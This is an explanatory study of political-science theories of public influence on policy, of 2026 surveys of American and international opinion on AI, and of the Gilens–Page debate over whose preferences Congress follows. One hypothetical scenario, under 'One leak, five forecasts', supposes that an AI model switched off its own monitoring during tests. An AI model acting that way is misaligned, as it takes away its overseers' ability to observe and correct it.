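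If the image changes, people who used to stay away start to feel entitled to intervene. They may take the issue to another committee, a court or a state government, and their involvement attracts others. Through this positive feedback, a modest event can have huge effects, much as one more grain of sand can start a landslide on a pile that has built up slowly. The theory's name, punctuated equilibrium, comes from evolutionary biology.

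Nuclear power is the standard example. While Americans associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, specialists controlled nuclear policy. They began to lose that control when opponents drew attention to accidents and environmental damage. Baumgartner and colleagues also discuss crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not think it is possible to say whether the coverage, the public concern or the hearings were the primary cause, which limits what the case can show about the public's influence.

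New institutions often survive after the public loses interest. If that happened with AI, six months of outcry could produce a regulator that lasts for decades.

Punctuated equilibrium predicts a pattern across many policies, with a great many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than gradual adjustment would produce. It cannot identify which issue will produce the next sudden change, much as geologists know how often small and large earthquakes occur but cannot date the next one. Critics therefore complain that it explains sudden changes only afterwards. The theory is much more useful for studying fifty years of budgets than for predicting whether one leaked document will change policy.

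### The public as a thermostat

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to a thermostat and policymakers to the furnace. When people want more of a policy than they have, they ask for it, and they stop asking if policymakers supply it. Falling demand for more regulation can therefore mean that the government has already provided it.

*Degrees of democracy* (2004), a working paper that preceded the book, puts this in a formula:

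R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is its relative preference, or demand for more. Surveys usually measure R by asking people whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. They seldom measure P*, because few people could say how many billions they would spend on schools.

Suppose that voters want AI regulation at level 7 on an invented scale and currently have level 2, so that R, the gap between the two, is 5. A scandal raises the level they want to 8, and R rises to 6. Congress then passes a law that raises regulation to level 6, and R falls to 2. Voters still want level 8, but a pollster might mistake the fall in R for a fall in support for regulation.

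The model also describes how policymakers respond. In one version, leaving out other influences such as which party governs, it is roughly:

change in policy = b × S × R

Here S is salience, from 0 to 1, and b measures how strongly policy responds. If S is close to 0, even a very large R has almost no effect on policy.

American defence spending is the usual example. Soroka and Wlezien found that a 3.3% increase in spending reduced net support for more spending by 2.1 points. Net support is the percentage of people who say the government spends "too little" minus the percentage who say it spends "too much". Net support also fell when spending rose in the five domestic areas they studied, including health and education.

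An obvious objection is that most people have little idea what their government spends. Soroka and Wlezien answer, in the Niskanen Center interview *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, that news coverage usually shows which way policy is moving and that the public as a whole picks this up. This seems plausible for budgets, which go up or down, but less convincing for AI laws, which sponsors may call tough and critics may call weak. Soroka and Wlezien also expect the public to react less where several governments make policy, because people find it harder to tell what "the government" is doing. Americans have this difficulty with AI, since some states are adding rules while the White House tries to remove them.

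### Quiet politics

Oxford political scientist Pepper Culpepper's main finding is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper (2010), *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). When few voters follow an issue, politicians gain little by mastering it, so they defer to people who already understand it, who often work for the companies concerned. They may also leave the details to committees full of industry experts. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper (2011)) attributes managers' influence to this deference and to their lobbying capacity, not to campaign donations. If he is right, banning donations from AI companies would leave much of their influence intact.

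Once voters start paying attention, deferring to a company becomes risky for politicians. *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (Culpepper, 2012) contrasts executive pay with the rules on corporate takeovers, which managers tend to dominate because few voters care about them. Swiss business leaders, for example, were united against a popular initiative on executive pay and lost. But business can still win when voters are paying attention. In another Swiss vote, business associations argued that an inheritance tax would destroy small firms and helped turn the public against it.

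Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, object that people construct an issue's salience, so it is not inherent. This is a serious problem for the theory, because if companies can keep an issue quiet, low salience is partly a result of their power as well as a cause of it. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, accepts that this is often true, but argues that some issues, such as immigration and income tax, typically attract attention. He is more worried that people now follow different news, which makes it harder for them to focus on the same issue at once.

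Schiff (2024) points out in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that technology policy has traditionally been a matter for experts. A scandal could therefore make a large difference. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tested this on 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. The others read a neutral article about a retailer.

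The scandal article made people angrier and raised the personal importance they gave to regulating technology companies by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. It also raised support for regulation in every country, with increases ranging from 0.10 points in Britain to 0.32 in the United States. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% after. These are large effects for one article, but the experiment did not test whether they would last or how legislators would respond. According to Prospect, Culpepper and Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that outrage can make it too embarrassing for lobbyists' allies to block a law, at least temporarily.

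### Availability cascades

None of these theories depends on whether the public is right to be alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how alarm can grow without any new evidence. They begin with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event to be likely if examples come easily to mind. A cascade then develops roughly as follows:

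1. A striking event gets people talking about a danger.
2. Others who know little about it treat that alarm as evidence.
3. People with doubts keep quiet, or pretend to agree, to protect their reputations.
4. The public now hears more about the danger and less from doubters, so the danger seems more likely, and still more people talk about it.

Activists, companies and officials who deliberately try to start this process are called "availability entrepreneurs". They may be right and honest, and Kuran and Sunstein say their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Discussing an Anthropic employee's widely read resignation, Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one.

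Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged the levels not at all threatening, but frightening stories continued. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, organised the residents and took two coffins to the state capitol to keep their plight in the news. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Anyone who questioned alarming new health studies risked fierce criticism, though other scientists later discredited the studies. By 1980, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on dangerous waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years.

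Kuran and Sunstein report that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. But in 2011 state researchers found more premature births than expected, so the fears may have been less exaggerated than they seemed in 1999.

Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants from mass demands and give scientific review a larger role. The best-known criticism of Sunstein's approach to risk is *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006), which argues that fears about risk also express people's cultural values. Someone who objects to AI judges may know how often they make mistakes and still think that a human being should pass sentence, in which case better statistics would not settle the disagreement.

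### One leak, five forecasts

Suppose an engineer leaks a report showing that a frontier developer's new model switched off its own monitoring during tests, and that managers left this out of a safety filing. A bill to require outside audits has already been sitting in a congressional committee for a year. The theories suggest different futures:

| Theory | After a week | After a year | After five years |
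|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | The bill's sponsors present it as the answer to the leak. | Congress has passed something close to the old bill, or the window has closed. | The law is in force, or its supporters are waiting for another window. |
| Punctuated equilibrium | The usual committee plans a hearing. | Usually, little has changed. Occasionally, courts, states and other committees have joined in, and Congress has created a regulator. | Any new regulator is still working, although few people pay attention. |
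| Thermostatic model | More people want stricter regulation. | If people still care, policy has moved towards what they want. | After a strong law, fewer people ask for more. Without one, demand may still be high. |
| Quiet politics | The company's allies in Congress stop defending it publicly. | If AI is still in the news, the law is stricter than companies wanted. If not, they have weakened it. | Industry experts are writing the technical rules out of public view. |
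| Availability cascade | The story spreads, and people with doubts keep them private. | Congress has acted on the danger in the headlines and neglected less vivid ones. | Many people still believe the story, even if investigators have discredited it. |

Angry headlines and a promised hearing in the first week are compatible with every row of the table, so they are little help in telling the theories apart. The differences are larger after five years. Suppose a poll then finds that people no longer ask for more regulation. On the thermostatic model, this may be because they got what they wanted. On Culpepper's theory, they may have stopped paying attention, which would give the company a chance to weaken the rules.

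### How to tell the theories apart

To help separate satisfaction from inattention, researchers could survey people before and after some states pass AI laws, asking whether they want more regulation and how important the issue is to them. If the thermostatic model is right, demand for more regulation should fall mainly in the states that passed laws. If people are just losing interest, the importance they give the issue should fall in every state. The comparison would be imperfect because residents of every state see much of the same national news.

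If a law closely follows a draft written before the leak, that also supports the multiple streams theory. This test is limited because an earlier draft can explain what a law contains but may not explain why it passed. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the EPA was already drafting a law before the 1978 publicity about Love Canal, but they think the publicity was crucial to its passage.

Researchers could test the theory of quiet politics by comparing what companies asked for with what they got, clause by clause. If the theory is right, companies will lose more often on provisions that make headlines and win more often on definitions, exemptions and technical standards. AI regulation is too new to provide the many more cases needed to test punctuated equilibrium, which concerns the sizes of policy changes over decades.

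An availability cascade should leave a gap between what people say publicly and what they believe privately, which anonymous surveys of legislators or AI researchers could reveal. Another test is how alarm changes after investigators show that a leaked report was misleading. If alarm falls quickly, people were probably following the evidence. If it hardly falls, repetition was probably sustaining it.

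Officials might also act without any public pressure, as they may have done after the Mythos announcement. This possibility complicates statistical tests of public influence too. The most useful test would compare disclosures that reach the public with equally serious ones that insiders make only to regulators. If the confidential reports led to new rules just as often, public opinion would probably not be the cause of the policy changes.

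## What surveys show about public views of AI

Testing these theories requires measuring what the public wants. In the autumn of 2026, American pollsters published new surveys on AI almost every week. Most respondents were uneasy about AI and wanted more regulation, but few ranked AI among the country's most important issues. Changing the question could also shift the results by tens of percentage points.

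### American opinion in 2026

In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

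People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want a permanent ban, a few more months of safety testing or just time to learn a new trade. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered more specific options and found that 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

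Quinnipiac also found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Slower development is hardly a drawback for the 77% who already wanted companies to stop or slow down. Questions that mention a drawback usually give better evidence, but this one would have been a stronger test if it had mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead.

Many Americans think AI companies and the government are doing too little about AI's risks. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In October, Reuters and Ipsos found that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress (reported by the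 Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, 2026, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*). The University of Southern California (USC) found that 76% of Americans, and even 73% of people who use AI daily, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared surveys from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos to check whether these negative views depended on any one question. All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the margins varied widely. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Ipsos survey, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

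| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | Dates in 2026 | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | The Associated Press and NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Reuters | Six days to 5 October | Registered voters |
| USC | USC's climate journalism centre, for a podcast | October | 2,980 adults |
| Pew | Pew Research Center, funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts | 22–28 June | 3,488 adults |
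| Gallup–Bentley | Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 adults |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March, and again in September | 1,397 adults in March |
| Annenberg | University of Pennsylvania | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults |

People are less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. In the same Ipsos survey, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

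### How opinion has changed

When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. Pew introduced the question then with a short definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the change since is probably too large for the different introduction alone to explain. A later Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026 found that views had become more negative during the year. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults drove a rise in worries about the environment and education.

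Other evidence for a rise within 2026 is mixed. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Navigator is a project in which Democratic pollsters advise progressives on messaging. Quinnipiac found that the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. Perhaps people became more worried about the country and the future without changing their minds about AI's effect on their own daily lives.

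Concern that AI will end humanity has become more partisan. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, a report by the commercial pollster YouGov on its own surveys. In a September 2026 poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

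The parties agree more about regulation. Navigator found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, and 68% in the USC survey said the government was doing too little. Republicans who doubt that AI will kill everyone can still want rules to protect children or truck drivers.

### Differences between countries

People in many other countries are more hopeful. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos conducts such surveys largely online, so its respondents in many poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole. People without internet access might answer differently.

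Gallup found a similar pattern, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. Within the United States, however, Navigator found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 11% and 58% of people who seldom or never use AI. The pattern across countries therefore does not establish that using AI makes people afraid of it, and something else must explain at least part of the difference. People in fast-growing economies may remember new technology making them richer, while people who are already comfortable may see more to lose.

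### An experiment on safety and innovation

In ordinary polls, respondents can say that both safety and innovation are very important. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey that made people choose between priorities. It was conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

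They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare two packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with one of two purposes, one of two kinds of rule-maker and one of two levels of authority. A typical pair might look like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
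| Who develops the rules | technology firms | government authorities |
| Where they apply | national level | international level |

Each respondent read a short account of the benefits and risks, then judged nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A respondent who wanted safety but distrusted technology firms had to decide which mattered more. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could isolate the average effect of each.

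Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. Preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

Twelve points sounds modest, but part of the reason is arithmetic. A 12-point gap means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. In about 43% of pairs, however, both proposals had the same purpose, so one of them had to win whatever people thought of it. If *s* is the share of wins for safety when the purposes differed, then:

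0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *s* = 56%

This gives an *s* of roughly 60%, which is how often respondents chose safety when they had to choose between safety and innovation.

Answers are far more lopsided when people are asked directly. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results with no named sponsor, describes an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters. Asked which they prioritise most in AI, 76% chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were unsure. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the difference probably comes from the task. Poll respondents could choose "safety" without giving anything up, whereas in the experiment that choice could mean accepting rules written by a technology company. In the experiment, 43.5% of US respondents also failed a demanding attention test, but excluding everyone who failed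 hardly changed the overall results.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India and China. In China it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Other preferences differed more:

- **Who makes the rules:** people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
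- **Where the rules apply:** people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. The Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

In these last results, Americans and Chinese were the only respondents who did not favour international rules. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that public opinion will push the two leading AI powers towards a treaty.

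People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. Left–right ideology made no difference to the choices, although the researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would prefer government regulation more strongly. Well-educated, well-paid professionals favoured safety less than other people did. If officials and executives resemble that group, they may underestimate how cautious everyone else is.

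Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policy is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want, and that the mismatch is greatest in the United States. But their experiment covered uses of AI such as policing, not whether anyone should build superintelligence. When people rated each proposal separately, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint, so a respondent who chose safety had not necessarily rejected innovation.

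### Strong preferences, low priority

A poll of 1,502 registered voters found agreement across parties that the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Yet the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they care about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor. The poll was the first from an organisation that Alex Bores, a New York politician, started in September 2026. The AI industry opposed Bores in his failed run for Congress, and he wants the Democratic Party to unite on AI, according to *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026).

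Given who sponsored the survey, AI's last-place ranking is more believable than the finding that the public should decide. A group that campaigns on AI has reason to show that voters care about it, so it gains little from a last-place ranking. The other finding is what Bores would want. If that question mentioned billionaires, respondents would also have found it hard to answer any other way.

Navigator's October survey let people choose five priorities for the president and Congress. AI was chosen by 21%, level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). AI's share had risen quickly, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August and 16% in September, when a widely read resignation from Anthropic was also in the news.

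Lists of issues like Navigator's may understate how much AI matters to voters, because a voter who chose "jobs and the economy" may have been thinking partly of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Fewer saw a threat from foreign competition for jobs (74%), large companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%).

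The public's demand for more regulation (R) is large, but the salience of the issue (S) is low, so the thermostatic model predicts that policymakers will respond weakly. Culpepper's theory predicts that companies have an advantage under the same conditions.

### Sampling error

A poll of 1,502 people can describe more than 150 million registered voters surprisingly well if pollsters choose the people at random. The likely error from chance is roughly:

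margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a particular answer. In the Bores poll, half of the 1,502 voters surveyed said that AI was moving too fast, so p = 0.5 and the margin is 2.5 percentage points. The true figure among all registered voters is therefore probably between 47.5% and 52.5%. "Probably" means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true figure.

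The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country. Halving it would take four times as many respondents, or about 6,000. Results for small groups within a poll are less certain, and a result for 500 Republicans would have a margin of 4.4 points.

Actual margins of error are often larger than those given by the formula for a simple random sample. For AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents, the formula gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points, but AP-NORC reports 2.9. Pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample, which makes the results more representative but less precise. AP-NORC's sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140 people.

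Small changes between polls can also be due to chance. Lange reported that the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. If each poll had 1,500 respondents, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 3.5 points, so chance alone could explain the three-point rise. A run of increases, like Navigator's, is better evidence of a real change.

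This arithmetic does not work properly if respondents choose themselves. Roser left out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. *Trump and AI* used web panels, and Lundgren and Tallberg used a commercial online panel with quotas for age, gender and education. Even if quotas give a sample the right number of young women, those women may still differ from young women who never join panels. Random assignment makes the experiment's comparisons between proposals more trustworthy than its estimates for whole countries.

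### Wording and sponsors

The wording of a question can affect poll results far more than sampling error does. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. ABC News and The Washington Post asked about the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 33% called it high. The 40-point difference is 16 times the Bores poll's margin of error.

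The two results are consistent, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can reasonably be very concerned and still deny that the risk is high. But a campaigner can use reputable polling to report that three-quarters of Americans fear for humanity's survival, and a lobbyist can use it to report that two-thirds do not see a high risk of extinction.

The answers a poll offers also affect its results. In Pew's June survey, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited, and 37% chose the middle answer, equally concerned and excited. A September poll for CNN found three-quarters of Americans more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY*. Some of the gap may be real change between June and September, but much of it probably comes from people who would have chosen a middle answer if the CNN poll had offered one.

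The clearest example of a sponsor's influence on poll results is from 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that the governor later vetoed. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that 59% of Californians supported the bill and 20% opposed it. That summer, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. Net support (support minus opposition) was 57 points higher in the institute's poll.

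Neither the institute's question nor the chamber's was a fair summary of the bill, but the chamber's was more slanted. The institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions, without mentioning any costs. The chamber told respondents that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out the orders of "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. It left out that the bill mainly concerned models costing more than $100 million to train.

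Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beforehand, so both polls mostly measured reactions to a description of the bill. Those reactions are still useful to a campaign manager who wants to know which arguments work. A legislator who wants to know what constituents think would learn more from a question that gave each side's best argument, ideally in words both sides had approved.

Sponsors can get helpful results without inventing anything, by choosing the questions and their order or by withholding a disappointing poll. The Future of Life Institute paid for its own poll on superintelligence. Its 64% figure matches AP-NORC's for "too fast", but the questions are different, and support for slowing AI down does not confirm support for a prohibition. The general finding that Americans want more regulation is much more reliable, because news organisations, universities and campaigners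 have all found it using different questions.

### Polls and consent

Polls are a good way to measure descriptive legitimacy, meaning people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. AI companies do badly on this measure. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. Distrusting someone is not quite the same as denying their right to decide, since people can accept the authority of an elected senator they distrust, but AI executives have no election to give them that authority.

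Polls show less clearly whom people would authorise instead. Navigator asked people to name up to three groups they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. Companies and international organisations had 21% each. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters may tell one pollster that the public should decide and another that experts should. These answers are compatible if the public chooses the experts or sets their goals.

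Polls can also provide evidence against claims that the public has already accepted transformative AI. CNN found that nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI surpassing human intelligence.

However, people who worry about AI do not always reject it, just as people accept surgery that frightens them. Half of Navigator's respondents named health and science among their most hopeful things about AI, and only 30% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. To find out who would refuse AI, pollsters would have to describe a specific risk and a specific benefit and ask whether people accept both.

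Researchers can use a poll to estimate what the wider public would say, but even 90% support would not be public consent, because respondents cannot give permission on behalf of other people. They also do not give permission for themselves, since nobody has told them that their answers would authorise anything. A poll is not democratic authorisation either, since most citizens have no chance to take part and no official has to follow the result.

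Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He worried about losing his job, and he had heard the comparisons with *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. A survey can accurately record his opinion, but that opinion is not consent, because he believes he has no power to refuse.

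## Statistical studies and experiments on whether lawmakers follow the public

Lawmakers might act on AI if millions of voters share Ron Theusch's worries, even though he may be right that one truck driver can't control it. Political scientists have looked for this influence by comparing polls with later policy, by tracking whether Congress takes up subjects after the public does, and by running experiments on legislators. Most of this research is about policy in general, and the little on AI mostly predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

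### The 1,779 policy questions

The most famous study of public influence in the United States is Gilens and Page (2014), *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Martin Gilens and a team of research assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. For every question, Gilens estimated support among Americans at the 50th percentile of income, who represented average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, who represented economic elites. The team also recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change, and searched news reports and government records to find out whether the government adopted it within four years.

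Gilens and Page analysed the results with regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. In simplified form, their model was:

chance of adoption = a + b₁ × average citizens' support + b₂ × elites' support + b₃ × interest groups' support

Each *b* is a coefficient, which measures how much the chance of adoption rises with that group's support. Gilens and Page first tested each group separately and then put all three into the model together:

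| | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seemed to matter a great deal when tested alone, but their coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero once the model included the other groups. The predicted chance that a change would be adopted was about 30% whether a small minority or a large majority of average citizens wanted it. The chance rose from 18% when one in five affluent Americans were in favour to 45% when four in five were.

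Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy. Policy can still match average opinion without responding to it, because average citizens often want the same things as the affluent.

More than 8,250 academic works have cited Gilens's research on this subject, according to *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026). Journalists went further than Gilens and Page and declared that the United States was an oligarchy.

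However, the "economic elites" in the data were only households at the 90th percentile, with an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns compares such a household to a family with two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page defend the measure with a 2011 survey in which the top 2% of earners agreed much more closely with the top 10% than with the average respondent. Enns replies that people at the 90th percentile still cannot stand in for the superrich. If he is right, the study cannot show how much influence the founders of an AI company have, because nobody measured the preferences of people like them.

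A less disputed finding from the same data is that American government is slow to change policy. Bashir (2015), a reanalysis, found that the government adopted 47% of the changes that at least 80% of median-income Americans favoured. The affluent did only slightly better, at 52%. At that rate, a federal law requiring independent AI safety standards, which Quinnipiac found 86% of people support, would have about an even chance of being adopted within four years.

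### Why influence is hard to separate

Across the 1,779 questions, support among affluent and middle-income people had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. Gilens and Page lowered this to 0.78 after correcting for survey errors. Either figure makes it hard to tell which group the government was following.

Suppose a country considers 100 proposals, and rich and middle-income people agree on 90 of them. Officials care only about the rich, but other pressures prevent them from doing what the rich want more than 60% of the time. On the 90 proposals where the two groups agree, middle-income people also get their way 60% of the time, so a researcher could easily think that officials were listening to them.

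Only the 10 disagreements can show which group officials follow. The rich will win six of them on average, but with so few cases, they would win five or fewer about 37% of the time by chance alone. The researcher might then conclude that officials treat both groups equally, or even favour the middle, when in fact officials do not care about the middle at all.

Regression has the same difficulty, because it too relies on the proposals where the groups differ. To test how badly this could mislead Gilens and Page, Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations as theirs. He set each group's true influence himself, giving average citizens a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the elites. In over a fifth of the trials, Gilens and Page's method still estimated the citizens' coefficient as essentially zero. When he made the two groups' preferences less alike, these extreme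 errors disappeared.

The simulation shows that Gilens and Page's near-zero estimate is weak evidence that average citizens are powerless. It does not prove that average citizens have influence, since a true coefficient of 0.03 is still more likely than one of 0.4 to produce the result that Gilens and Page reported.

### What happens when the groups disagree

A simpler approach is to ignore the proposals on which most of the rich and most of the middle class agree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien did this with Gilens's data in *When do the Rich Win?*. Majorities of the two groups were on the same side of 1,594 proposals (89.6%) and on opposite sides of the other 185. The rich got their way on 98 of those 185 (53%) and the middle class on 87 (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The victories of the rich did not always move policy to the right. For example, a majority of the rich supported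 access to the abortion pill RU-486 while a majority of the middle class opposed it, and the rich got their way.

Two groups can win about equally often without having equal influence, because a group that opposes change will often win in a system that seldom changes anything. In these disagreements, the rich wanted the change in 107 cases and the middle in 78, and the government adopted about a third of the proposals overall. If it had adopted a third of each group's proposals, the rich would have won about 87 times and the middle about 98. Instead, the rich won about 98 times and the middle about 87.

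A more informative comparison is therefore how often each group obtained a change that the other opposed. Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. This suggests that the rich had an advantage, but far from the complete dominance that the regression showed. However, the count treats every policy as equally important, so it would miss an advantage concentrated in a few very valuable decisions.

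### The argument between Enns and Gilens

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, has criticised Gilens's conclusions for more than a decade. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) examined proposals that middle-income people and the rich supported to different degrees. Even on these, policy ended up about where it would have been if policymakers had followed middle-income people and ignored the rich. This can happen because the two groups tend to rank proposals similarly, even when one group supports all of them more strongly.

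In his reply, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. He calculated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 policies would have turned out differently between 1981 and 2004.

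Twenty policies could matter a great deal if they included major taxes or trade agreements. Coincidence is also a poor safeguard for the public because it works only while the groups agree, and they may not agree on AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's international experiment, well-educated, well-paid professionals gave safety less priority than other people did.

Enns made a more technical criticism in 2026. Gilens had tried to get around the problem of agreement by studying only proposals on which support differed by more than 10 percentage points between two income groups. This seems sensible, but Enns shows that it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists within separate groups of data disappears or reverses when a researcher combines them. Here is an invented example, with equal numbers of proposals in each row:

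| Who is keener on the proposal | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 30% |

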